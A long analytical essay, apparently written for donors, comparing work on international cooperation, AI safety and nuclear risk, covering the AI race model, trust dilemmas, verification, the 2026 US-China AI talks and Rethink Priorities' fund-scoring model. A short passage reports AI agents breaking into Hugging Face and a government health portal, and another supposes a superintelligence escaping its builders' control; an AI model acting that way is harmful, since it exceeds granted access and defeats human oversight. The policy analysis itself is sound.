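General work to reduce international tension might help with several dangers, while targeted work tries to reduce one. 80,000 Hours identifies five ways in which great-power conflict could lead to an existential catastrophe: conventional war, nuclear war, biological weapons, AI and future technologies. But its best guess is that reducing the chance of conflict is at least ten times harder than reducing a specific risk by the same amount. If reducing conflict had five times the benefit, working on it would still be at most half as effective as working on a specific risk. 80,000 Hours therefore recommends that most people work on a specific risk, unless they would be at least two or three times more effective at working on great-power war.

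80,000 Hours warns that this calculation is very rough. It also treats the five risks as if they were equally large. On Ord's figures, AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear weapons carry a combined risk of about 13.4%. If lower tension cut all three by the same proportion, the benefit would be:

- 1.3 times that of the same proportional cut in AI risk alone
- 4 times that of the same cut in pandemic risk alone
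- 134 times that of the same cut in nuclear risk alone

If broad work is ten times harder than targeted work, targeted work on AI or pandemics does more good than broad work, but targeted nuclear work does only about a thirteenth as much. The nuclear result depends heavily on Ord's low estimate for nuclear weapons. In the forecasts of the Persuasion Tournament's experts, the extinction risks from AI and nuclear weapons add up to only 6.5 times the nuclear risk alone, so targeted nuclear work would do more good than broad work that affected only those two risks. On either set of figures, a donor who would otherwise fund AI safety has little reason to switch to general peace-building.

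Ord himself worries that people will apply the idea of risk factors too readily. Almost anything that improves society, including better education, might slightly reduce existential risk, so they could end up doing generic work that millions of others already support. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he also said that even a very large risk factor may be a poor target if so many things affect it that one person's contribution is tiny.

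Broad work has the advantage of building institutions and working relationships that could help governments respond to dangers nobody has identified yet. A project on one weapon or technology can do this only by accident. But the benefit is almost impossible to estimate, and a donor could use it to justify nearly any spending on diplomacy.

Brookings (2025) argues that the American focus on great-power war obscures other existential threats, including some involving AI. It accepts that the United States needs to deter China and Russia, since a nuclear war could leave no long-term future to protect. But a donor who funds another study of military deterrence may do little for cooperation against the other threats.

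Cooperation on a specific risk avoids some weaknesses of both approaches. 80,000 Hours thinks there is a particular shortage of people who understand both international relations and a field such as AI or biosecurity. A dialogue between such people has a clear subject, and a donor can check whether it produces a proposal. The participants may also build relationships that help in a different crisis, but the grant should be worth making without that benefit.

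## Would international cooperation make advanced AI safer?

International cooperation would make advanced AI safer if it gave developers less reason to trade safety for speed. So far the argument for this is stronger than the evidence. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to discuss AI and warn each other about serious incidents, but neither promised to slow down, and private companies rather than governments build the leading systems.

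### Tomasik's four premises

Tomasik's case for cooperation on AI depends on four premises:

- Governments will end up controlling the most advanced AI.
- Hostility between governments will make them take more risks in building it.
- Cooperation will reduce that hostility.
- Donors can help to bring cooperation about.

He thought the US military would eventually confiscate such a project from Google or Facebook, unless the project had already overtaken the military in secret. He allowed three exceptions: an unexpected leap in capability, a project that stayed hidden, and developers who moved to a country where no one could seize their work.

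None of these explains why companies still lead in 2026. Their work is not secret, and the US government has left it to them. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AI as capable as people. But Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, found that such ideas had not yet had much influence on American policy.

Governments still have some control. For example, the United States restricts exports of advanced chips and tests new models for hacking ability. But an agreement between states now works only if each government can make its own companies comply. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that before either government could warn the other of an AI incident, it would need a system that required its major AI companies to report serious incidents.

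Because private companies lead AI development, better relations between Washington and Beijing would not necessarily make it safer. They would not make two American companies more careful if those companies were competing for the same customers. They would help if fear of China keeps Washington from regulating those companies, and there is some evidence that it does. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), President Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

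Tomasik thought a race among a dozen private developers could easily be worse than one between governments, because so many parties might never reach a compromise. If so, racing is more dangerous and diplomacy is a less direct remedy than if his first prediction had been correct.

### How a race reduces safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the premise about hostility into a mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability *c* between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is:

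score = c − s

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 values a rival's success as much as its own, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers it as bad as a disaster.

If two teams have µ = 1 and an enmity of 1, and neither knows how capable either of them is, both will choose a safety level of 0.5. If one of them cut its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning would rise by one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.5 more to it than losing, so it would gain 0.005. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases a disaster would be one percentage point more likely, so it would lose 0.005. Neither team can do better by changing its choice, and the risk of disaster is 50%.

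With *n* teams that know nobody's capability, the general result is:

risk of disaster = 1 − µ ÷ (e × n)

In this model, the risk of an AI disaster is zero if µ, the importance of capability relative to skimping on safety, is at least the enmity between teams (e) multiplied by the number of teams (n). In an example where two teams face a 50% risk, having five teams raises it to 80%, because a team that expects to win only one time in five has less to lose by skimping on safety. Halving the enmity between the two teams would remove the risk, but diplomats would rarely achieve that. Reducing enmity by a tenth would lower the risk from 50% to about 44%.

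Knowing more makes the race more dangerous than complete ignorance does. A team that knows it is weak will rarely win if it is careful, so it has little to lose by cutting precautions. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team:

leader's safety = lead ÷ e

Suppose the lead is 0.2 and the enmity 0.5, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. The second team would have to reduce its safety to 0.2 to catch up. Its project would then be worth 0.2 to it, the same as letting the leader win (0.4 × 0.5). If the leader were any more careful, the second team would have a reason to overtake it.

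The formulas give these risks of disaster, with µ = 1:

| Case | Nobody's capability is known | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1, precautions half as costly | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The third row can represent technical safety research. If research halved the speed that a team loses by being careful, it would have the same effect as doubling µ. In this example, that does at least as much good as halving enmity, and more if each team knows only its own capability. The model doesn't show which would be cheaper for a donor. Armstrong and colleagues doubted that anyone could do much about µ, except by steering research towards approaches where recklessness gains little.

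Adding teams can lower the risk. If µ is 5, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%. The risk falls because only weak teams cut precautions, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

These percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes that the first powerful AI determines the whole outcome, that all teams dislike each other equally and that safety always reduces speed. It also omits the fact that real companies lose customers when their products do harm. The direction of the effects is more credible than their size. At an enmity of 0.5, the risk is lower if teams know one another's capabilities than if each knows only its own, but at an enmity of 1 this openness brings no benefit. Openness about progress may therefore be safer after diplomacy has improved relations than before.

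### The case for racing

Some people think a race is dangerous but losing it would be worse. They expect artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks, to give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, compared that advantage to the one nuclear weapons give. On this view, no rival's promise is reliable enough, so the United States and its allies should build superintelligence first and use it to protect democracy.

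The race model partly supports this view, because a team with a larger lead can take more precautions. But the leader's safety improves only if its lead grows by a larger percentage than the enmity it provokes. If the lead rises from 0.2 to 0.3 while enmity rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the leader's safety stays at 0.4.

Katzke and Futerman accept the assumption about military advantage for the sake of argument and conclude that racing would then be self-defeating. Like Brundage, they warn that a state about to lose its nuclear deterrent might strike first. Secrecy would not solve this, because the lead disappears if spies can steal the work, and the other side has more reason to attack if they can't.

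Winning a race to build advanced AI would also be dangerous. A system able to defeat any army could also defeat the state that built it. It could gain such an advantage only by improving very quickly, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. Even if it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would have overwhelming power over their own country and could end the democracy the project was meant to protect.

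Katzke and Futerman therefore reject the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which racing pays whatever the rival does. They call the situation a trust dilemma: each state would rather hold back if the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. A state should hold back if:

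10p > 2p + 1 × (1 − p)

This is true whenever *p* is above one in nine, or about 11%, so even a suspicious government could agree to restraint. But the payoffs are illustrative, and the result depends on them. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, the government would need to be at least 50% confident that its rival would show restraint. If racing alone were worth 12, racing would be better whatever the rival did, and the states would be back in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

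The dispute is about whether a government would rather win alone than have both sides hold back. A government that expects to control the system, and trusts itself with it, may well prefer to win. Even a government that takes the dangers seriously might race, as another of Katzke and Futerman's examples shows. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and that if it doesn't, there is a 20% chance that China will build one with an equally bad result. On those numbers alone, the United States should build. An inspection system that lowered the 20% to below 10% would reverse the decision.

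Neither side of this argument is very persuasive to someone who doubts the military advantage it assumes. James Fearon's reasons for thinking that AI would not enable a successful first strike apply here too. If AI instead spreads gradually through economies, rivals can keep up, and a country can seek a general technological lead without racing to build superintelligence.

### Could anyone verify an agreement?

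John McGinnis, whom Tomasik quotes, thought a global agreement on AI weapons would face the same "insuperable obstacles" as nuclear disarmament. The weapons bring power and prestige, and he believed international institutions could not check that nobody was making them.

Katzke and Futerman concede much of this. Arms control requires inspectors to see enough to catch cheating without learning secrets that would help their own country in a war. That is easier when a technology's military uses look different from its civilian ones and when the technology isn't spread throughout the economy. AI in general meets neither condition, so they too expect broad controls on it to fail.

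Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence could be easier to control by international agreement than other AI. With current methods, building it would take the largest data centres, which satellites can see, and no country's economy depends on it yet. They also think inspectors wouldn't need to catch every violation, because they see the race to build it as a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back if it is moderately confident that the others will too. They admit that verification would become harder if developers could spread the work over many sites or use far fewer chips.

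If superintelligence grows out of the models that private companies already sell, inspectors would also have to distinguish permitted from forbidden training inside the same building. They would need to see much more than the size of a data centre, and companies would have commercial reasons to refuse that access. McGinnis's objection is therefore stronger against a ban on building a particular kind of system than against a limit on the total computing power in one place.

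Verification would also not be enough if leaders did not want an agreement. Greenwood's doubts about past arms control apply fully to a technology that both governments badly want.

### What rivals can safely share

Governments could cooperate on safety research without agreeing to any limits. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) identifies four risks of doing so. The research could make everyone's AI more powerful, help a rival more than one's own country, reveal secrets or give a partner an opportunity for sabotage.

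International cooperation on AI safety risks speeding up AI, because some safety methods also make models more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, can do both. Tomasik pointed out that secrecy slows progress on both safety and capability, so he was unsure whether sharing would help overall. Cooperation could limit this risk by focusing on subjects that don't teach anyone how to build a better model, such as measuring how much computing power a training run used.

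Rival countries shared safety technology during the Cold War. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Both countries gained from preventing an accidental explosion, and the locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

Bucknall and colleagues examine four areas of AI research in this way:

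| Area | Example | Main danger | How partners could limit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a developer used | Inspectors learn about a rival's hardware, or a hidden flaw lets one side fake compliance | Develop the tools openly and pay people to find flaws |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Countries push standards that favour their own companies | Write down only what all sides already know |
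| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster for safety research | A partner uses it to build more powerful or harmful systems | Restrict its use, or share only testing software |
| Evaluations | Joint tests of a model's hacking ability | Methods that bring out a model's full abilities help a rival improve its own | Test for less sensitive faults, such as false or biased answers |

They judge that rivals could share work on verification and protocols more easily than work on infrastructure and evaluations. But they did not compare the benefits of cooperating in each area, and some areas may be safe to share only because they matter less. Protocols avoid most of the dangers because they record existing knowledge, but this also limits what they add.

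Research on verification has more to offer a donor. Both sides are more likely to trust a tool they built together, and such a tool might make possible an agreement that is impossible today. Western and Chinese academics have already proposed the subject at an unofficial dialogue. A grant would pay engineers to do technical research, but its value would depend on governments using the result.

### Can talk of a race start one?

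A friend warned Tomasik that publicising the danger of an AI race might make governments start one sooner. Cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy, had already agreed in a discussion with the philosopher David Chalmers that the government would not try to prevent advanced AI, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first.

Tomasik was not very worried. The idea of extremely powerful AI was already familiar from films, and governments could not verify limits on a technology they didn't understand. If they thought about the problem decades in advance, they would also have time to negotiate before falling far behind.

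The race to build advanced AI is now largely public, so a donor is unlikely to reveal it to anyone new. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reported that Trump called the United States the world leader in superintelligence at a summit of Pacific leaders in November 2026.

But a campaign could still make it worse. Telling a government that superintelligence would let its first owner dominate the world gives that government a strong reason to build it. Katzke and Futerman's argument carries this risk too, since a reader may accept its premise about military advantage but reject its conclusion. Tomasik suggested promoting cooperation for other reasons. One such reason is preventing accidents, which American and Chinese officials now cite themselves.

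### Why MIRI changed course

Since 2023 MIRI has put an international halt ahead of technical research, because it doubts that alignment research will succeed in time. That year its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, argued in *Time* magazine that countries should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke a moratorium. Katzke and Futerman think that fear of the race might be enough to make states comply, but leaders on both sides would have to share that fear. By November 2024 MIRI was also applying some of its technical skills to governance, and its technical governance team had published a report on ways to verify agreements about AI development.

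Pessimism about research can justify such a change even if a treaty is very unlikely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers have a 2% chance of solving alignment in time, and would have a 40% chance if governments agreed to a halt. An organisation that raised the probability of a halt by 0.1 percentage points would then raise the chance of success by 0.038 percentage points. To do as much good through research, it would have to raise the 2% chance to 2.038%. That is an increase of about a fiftieth, which is a lot for one small institute.

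If the chance is instead 30% without a halt and 40% with one, the same work towards a halt would add only 0.01 percentage points. Research could match that by improving the 30% chance by one part in 3,000. A donor who is optimistic about technical research therefore has little reason to follow MIRI.

MIRI's decision is also only weak evidence that diplomacy works, because it reflects lower hopes for research rather than new evidence that states are willing to sign an agreement. Donors who share MIRI's pessimism could still reasonably prefer a small chance of a halt to a small chance of a technical solution.

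### The talks of 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

The next large step came on 25 September 2026, at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, when the US and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. The US government calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese government calls it the AI Dialogue, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both governments said they would hold the next exchange by the end of November.

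On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent outlined Washington's aims, saying he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. These methods fall within an area that Bucknall and colleagues consider harder to share, so the choice of tests will matter. He also said nobody should have illusions about the two countries' differences.

On 16 November the United States announced new rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reported that Beijing threatened countermeasures. The rules took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Tomasik's argument requires cooperation to reduce the rivalry over AI, and the warmth of that meeting is therefore poor evidence that it had.

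After the meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go further than the 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but the claim comes from a television interview, not a signed text. The Chinese state news agency described Xi's position more generally, as a wish to keep AI under human control, in a statement quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

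A treaty limiting AI development seems unlikely soon. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Xi had called in July for AI to be a "symphony of international cooperation", but China is behind in AI and would benefit from sharing. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September agreement might already be close to the most cooperation the relationship could support.

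The incident channel could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it isn't meant to end the race and gives developers no new reason to be careful. The risk of such a mistake is real. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 AI agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If something similar happened to a Chinese hospital, Beijing might have to decide quickly whether Washington was responsible.

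For now, the channel lacks most of the details it needs to be useful. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, as of 17 November, public statements did not say who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Triolo thinks the governments need dedicated technical staff and an agreed threshold for warning each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm.

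This gives donors a more definite project than they had before September. They could pay American and Chinese specialists to draft a common definition of an AI incident, propose a threshold and run exercises with imaginary accidents. Such a grant could earn some credit for making the channel work, but not for creating it, since the two presidents agreed to set it up. Within a year or two, a donor could check whether both governments had appointed staff, adopted a threshold and exchanged a test message.

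## What do models that compare the causes on one scale find?

Rethink Priorities has built two models that score AI safety and other causes on a single scale. In examples it published with the newer model, a nuclear fund scores about ten times as high as an AI safety fund. That lead depends on a few extreme simulations and on how Rethink Priorities divides extinction risk among its possible causes, a division it considers highly uncertain.

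### The 2023 model

In 2023 Rethink Priorities released a tool that compared projects in global health, animal welfare and existential risk by healthy years of life gained per $1,000. Users entered a range for each uncertain input, and the software drew 150,000 sets of values from those ranges.

In each simulation of a project meant to prevent extinction, the software randomly determined whether an extinction event would happen in the next few decades, and whether the project prevented it, caused it or made no difference. In most simulations the project made no difference. When it did change the outcome, the software counted the years of human life gained or lost.

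The results therefore depended on very rare cases. As an invented example, suppose a project has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction, and success would be worth a trillion years of life. Its expected impact is a million years. But a run of 150,000 simulations has only about a 14% chance of including a success. The estimated impact would be 6.7 million years if the run included one success and zero if it included none. A billion simulations would include about 1,000 successes, enough to bring the estimate within a few per cent of the right answer.

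Real runs were even less stable, because a project could also backfire. By default, Rethink Priorities gave AI projects a "nontrivial" chance of raising the risk. When its model allowed for a long future, the estimated value of reducing existential risk could be positive in one run and negative in the next, and it stabilized only after billions of simulations. More simulations remove this error but don't correct bad guesses about the inputs.

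The two inputs that mattered most were how long humanity's descendants survive and how fast they spread through space. Rethink Priorities assumed that they would expand at the same speed in every direction, so the volume they settle grows with the cube of the speed. A simulation with ten times the speed has about 1,000 times the volume to fill with people. The default setting avoided this by ignoring everything after 1,000 years and limiting the population to what Earth can support.

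The software also drew every input independently, which Rethink Priorities warned could reverse a result. For example, if projects were more likely to backfire in the futures where humanity spreads fastest, work on existential risk could have a hugely negative expected value.

Rethink Priorities' 2023 model gave reducing existential risk a much higher long-term expected value than the other causes when it used inputs the organization found plausible. But Rethink Priorities called the model inadequate for definitive comparisons. For a donor choosing between AI and nuclear work, the model is more useful as a warning about how such estimates behave than as a ranking.

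### How the Cross-Cause Fund works

On 20 May 2026, Rethink Priorities launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which pools donations and uses a new model to divide them among eight other funds (Rethink Priorities 2026). Two of these are Longview Philanthropy's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund and Frontier AI Fund. The others support work on biosecurity, global health, lead exposure and animal welfare. The first round distributed more than $700,000 (Nenadov Webster, *Cross-Cause Fund*).

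Scoring funds instead of causes makes the comparison more practical, because donors can give to a fund. It also broadens the comparison, because the nuclear fund supports nuclear policy in general, not just nonproliferation, and the AI fund isn't limited to technical research. A high score for either fund would not show that the average project in its field is cost-effective.

Rethink Priorities first simulates what extra money for each fund would achieve. For the three funds that work on catastrophic risks, it counts the expected years of life saved. It sorts the effects into six periods, from the first five years to more than 500 years from now, and summarises them in eight ways. One is a plain average, and others give less weight to very optimistic simulations or more weight to harm.

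The second step is to define worldviews, which are sets of moral and empirical assumptions for scoring the funds. At launch there were 14, and Rethink Priorities gave each a credence, meaning a probability or weight. Five of them, with a combined credence of 30%, excluded everything more than 100 years in the future.

Each worldview then turns a fund's simulated effects into one score. For a single kind of effect, such as years of life saved, the formula is:

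score = moral weight × sum over the six periods of (effect in the period × weight of the period)

Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* illustrates this with the lives that GiveWell's fund saves. The effects in the six periods are 11,706, 910, 325, 65, 0 and 0. If the first four periods have weights of 1, 0.95, 0.85 and 0.7, and a year of life has a moral weight of 1, the lives saved add about 12,900 points. Reduced disability and higher incomes bring GiveWell's total to about 20,000.

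A fund that might prevent extinction can score far higher, because Rethink Priorities counts the generations who would otherwise never live. The effect in the last period is around 10³² years of life, so even a weight of 0.1 for that period gives a score of around 10³¹.

These numbers rely partly on the assumption that humanity is living through an unusually dangerous time and will be much safer if it survives. If the yearly risk of extinction stayed at 0.1% forever, humanity would last another 1,000 years on average. If it fell to 0.0001%, the average would be a million years. This assumption greatly increases the value of preventing extinction compared with work such as treating malaria. It matters much less for the choice between AI and nuclear work, because preventing extinction from AI or from nuclear war saves the same future.

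In the last step, Rethink Priorities allocates an assumed budget of $200 million in portions of $2 million. After each portion, it lowers the scores of the funds that received money to reflect diminishing returns. It bases each fund's rate of decline on its own assessments and on advice from outside experts and fund managers.

### The scores of the AI and nuclear funds

The walkthrough gives scores, based on data from 31 March 2026, for a worldview that counts only humans and gives some weight to the distant future. The risk-neutral scores are plain averages of the simulations. The upside-sceptical scores give full weight to the worst 97.5% of simulations, rapidly decreasing weight to better ones, and none to the best 0.1%.

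| Fund | Work | Risk-neutral score | Upside-sceptical score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel Bio | Biosecurity | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ |
| Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund | Nuclear policy | 1.11 × 10³¹ | −5.21 × 10²⁹ |
| Frontier AI Fund | AI safety | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | −2.71 × 10³¹ |
| GiveWell | Global health | 20,024 | 19,796 |
| Lead Exposure Action Fund | Lead exposure | 18,689 | 16,994 |

On the risk-neutral scores, the next dollar does about ten times as much good in the nuclear fund as in the AI fund. A simpler calculation, which uses the Persuasion Tournament's forecasts and the 2026 funding totals and assumes logarithmic returns, gives a similar 12-fold nuclear advantage. The agreement may be a coincidence, because the simpler calculation leaves out the chance of backfiring, which seems to explain much of the AI fund's low score.

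We can estimate the size of that part from the two columns. Discounting the AI fund's best simulations lowers its score by about 2.8 × 10³¹, so its risk-neutral score of 0.11 × 10³¹ is the difference between a gain of about 2.8 × 10³¹ in those simulations and a loss of about 2.7 × 10³¹ in the rest. If Rethink Priorities has overestimated the gain by 4%, the score should be zero. If the true gain is 36% larger than its estimate, the AI fund should score as high as the nuclear fund.

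The nuclear fund's score is much less sensitive to errors in the estimates. Its best simulations add about 1.16 × 10³¹, and the rest subtract only 0.05 × 10³¹. The score would still be positive if Rethink Priorities had overestimated the gain 20-fold. So these figures are stronger evidence that nuclear work does good overall than that it is ten times better than AI work.

Rethink Priorities runs thousands to millions of simulations for each fund, according to its *Methodology*. If the results vary as widely as they did in 2023, that may be too few to measure a small difference between two huge numbers. The newer simulations may be more stable, but a donor should see the AI score from several separate runs before relying on it.

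A negative upside-sceptical score does not mean that a fund usually does harm. Suppose a project has no effect in 980 of 1,000 simulations, gains 100 points in 12 and loses 100 in eight. The average is 0.4 points. Without the best 25 simulations, it is about −0.8, although by far the most likely result is still no effect. Rethink Priorities says the scores are negative because the most likely outcome is slightly harmful, but a few serious failures would be enough to produce them.

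### How the scores become an allocation

The AI fund receives no money in any of the walkthrough's seven sample allocations. With $10 million and the risk-neutral scores, all the money goes to Sentinel Bio. With $100 million, Sentinel Bio receives $60 million and the nuclear fund $40 million. The nuclear fund's effectiveness would have to fall to about a tenth of its current level before the AI fund received any money.

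The $40 million is more than all philanthropists combined now give to nuclear work in a year, so Rethink Priorities must predict how well the nuclear fund would spend far more money than it has handled before. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* acknowledges that a recommended allocation can be several times a fund's present budget. In such cases, part of the money may be held back until good opportunities appear.

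When worldviews disagree, the result also depends on how Rethink Priorities combines them. In one example, the upside-sceptical worldview has a credence of 80% and the risk-neutral one has 20%. If $10 million is divided in proportion to credence and each share goes to the fund that scores highest under that worldview, GiveWell receives $8 million and Sentinel Bio $2 million. Another method averages each fund's scores, weighted by credence, and gives everything to the fund with the highest average. Sentinel Bio then receives all $10 million, because a fifth of its risk-neutral score of 10³¹ is far more than GiveWell's 20,000.

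Under the averaging method, the AI fund's score becomes negative once the donor gives the upside-sceptical worldview about 4% credence, while the nuclear fund's stays positive until that credence reaches about 96%. On these figures, a donor who uses this method and is only slightly suspicious of the most optimistic simulations would give nothing to AI.

Because no method is generally accepted, Rethink Priorities used nine at launch and averaged their allocations, giving more weight to the methods it found more convincing. By November 2026 it used six. It favours bargaining methods, which treat the worldviews as delegates negotiating over the budget. These methods prevent one worldview from taking all the money just because its numbers are enormous.

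### What the Cross-Cause Fund recommends

The actual fund uses many more worldviews than the examples do, and its recommended split does include AI. Rethink Priorities publishes the percentages on the fund's website and revises them as its data and methods change. The split at launch was dated 18 May 2026.

Two readers' comments on the launch give an idea of how the money was divided. One put animal welfare at 46% in May. In August, another wrote that animal welfare received 2.5 times as much as human welfare, that "AI risk" received twice as much as human welfare, and that AI accounted for a third of the fund. If animal welfare was still at about 46%, those ratios imply 18% for human welfare and 37% for AI, which leaves nothing for biosecurity or nuclear weapons. The August reader therefore probably meant all three catastrophic-risk funds, which together would have received a little over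 a third of the money, with a smaller share for AI alone.

The May commenter thought that progress in AI made it hard to justify so much money for animal welfare. At launch, Rethink Priorities had already cut the scores of all funds outside AI by 40%, to allow for the possibility that AI kills everyone or makes the funds' work pointless. Marcus Davis, replying for the organisation, said he chose 40% after informally asking several people, some of them at AI companies. He wanted to replace this with a formal survey.

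Davis also reported that raising the reduction to 90% would not send much more money to AI. It would lower the total for catastrophic risks, because the reduction also applies to biosecurity and nuclear work. The March scores, which include no such reduction, help explain the small effect on AI. Taking 40% off the nuclear fund's risk-neutral score leaves it six times as high as the AI fund's. Taking off 90% makes the two almost exactly equal.

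Applying the same reduction to every other cause is crude, because a nuclear agreement might become worthless after an AI catastrophe but might also stop a crisis over AI from turning into a nuclear war. Davis thought later versions could treat nuclear weapons and biological risks differently for reasons like this. By November, Rethink Priorities had replaced the single reduction with a multiplier for each fund, which can be above 1 if AI is expected to make the fund's work more effective. The model deals with extinction separately. The March scores show how the model works, but they predate this change and are not its latest results for the two funds.

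### Why the split among catastrophic risks is uncertain

In *Cross-Cause Fund*, Rethink Priorities says it is less confident in the split among the AI, biosecurity and nuclear funds than in the rest of the allocation. To score these funds, its researchers have to decide how much of the total extinction risk comes from each source, and small changes in those shares can redirect a lot of money.

In the first example, Sentinel Bio receives the entire $10 million even though it scores less than 1% more than the nuclear fund. If Rethink Priorities had put the nuclear share of extinction risk at 10.1% instead of 10%, the nuclear fund would have received all of it. Such small changes matter less when the budget is larger, because diminishing returns cause the money to begin alternating between the two funds.

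Forecasters disagree widely about how much of the total risk comes from nuclear weapons. If AI and nuclear weapons were the only dangers, the nuclear share would be about 15% on the forecasts of the Persuasion Tournament's experts and about 1% on Ord's estimates. If total risk were the same in both cases, a grant that cut nuclear risk by a given proportion would score about 15 times as high on the experts' figures as on Ord's.

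That is enough to reverse the order of Longview's two funds. Suppose the March scores assumed an extinction risk from AI five times as large as the risk from nuclear weapons. A donor who accepts the same AI risk, but agrees with Ord that it is 100 times the nuclear risk, should divide the nuclear fund's score by 20. This lowers it to about 5.6 × 10²⁹, half the AI fund's score.

Suppose the AI risk is five times the nuclear risk. For the nuclear fund to do ten times as much good per dollar, as the scores imply, a dollar must reduce nuclear risk by a percentage 50 times as large as the percentage by which it reduces AI risk, after allowing for grants that backfire. If the AI risk is 100 times the nuclear risk, the percentage must be 1,000 times as large. A 50-fold difference is believable because the nuclear field has about a sixtieth of the money. A 1,000-fold difference would need another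 explanation, such as a high chance that AI grants do harm.

Rethink Priorities lists the size of these cuts as a second uncertain assumption. Experts can make more considered guesses, but combining many guesses in a detailed model does not make any of them better supported.

Donors can run the model with their own values through the Donor Compass, a free online tool. They can change how much they care about the distant future, how they treat risk and how they combine worldviews. But they can't change Rethink Priorities' estimates of what each fund achieves, which include its assumptions about how much extinction risk comes from each threat. A donor who disagrees about the danger from nuclear weapons would have to rescale the scores by hand, as in the example using Ord's figures.

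In May, Rethink Priorities promised a detailed analysis of how its results change with different inputs, and in November it was still preparing one. The analysis would be most useful to a donor choosing between Longview's two funds if it included a table showing how each fund's share changes with the division of extinction risk and the AI fund's chance of backfiring.

### Effects that the model leaves out

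The model counts only a fund's direct effects, so it leaves out any reduction in AI risk from the nuclear fund's work and any reduction in nuclear risk from the AI fund's. Rethink Priorities hoped to add indirect effects later in 2026. These effects could change the ranking because they may be much larger for one fund than for the other.

Grants can also affect one another. Rethink Priorities thinks this matters most in AI, where several groups try to influence the same governments and one group's mistake could discredit the others. Large AI funders may also step in when a donor doesn't give, which is less likely in a small field like nuclear policy.

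As a fund grows, it can become less effective because its later projects are less likely to succeed or because they are more likely to do damage. Rethink Priorities' model does not yet separate these two causes of diminishing returns. Its estimate would be adequate if extra money for AI policy only paid for projects that were more likely to fail harmlessly, but if the money mostly raised the chance of a backfire, a cautious donor should stop giving sooner than the model implies.

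Longview has given grants to Rethink Priorities, which discloses this and says that it evaluates the funds independently. Since Longview runs both the nuclear and the AI fund, the connection gives Rethink Priorities no obvious reason to favour one over the other. It could matter more when these funds are compared with global health or animal welfare.

Nick Laing, a critic of the launch, also worried about bias from the research team, which he thought leaned towards animal welfare and catastrophic risks. He thought a project with so many judgement calls needed people with more varied views. Davis disputed this description of the team and asked critics to identify particular inputs that were wrong. Laing and Davis both wished that other groups would build similar models. Rethink Priorities made both the 2023 model and the new one, so agreement between them would be weak evidence that either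 was right.

### Where international cooperation fits

Neither model gives international cooperation a separate score. In 2023 Rethink Priorities left out projects to improve how institutions make decisions, because their effects are hard to model. The Cross-Cause Fund covers some cooperation indirectly, since Longview's nuclear fund pays for unofficial talks between rival states. But its model scores nuclear work as a whole, so it can't show whether those talks are better or worse than the nuclear fund's other grants.

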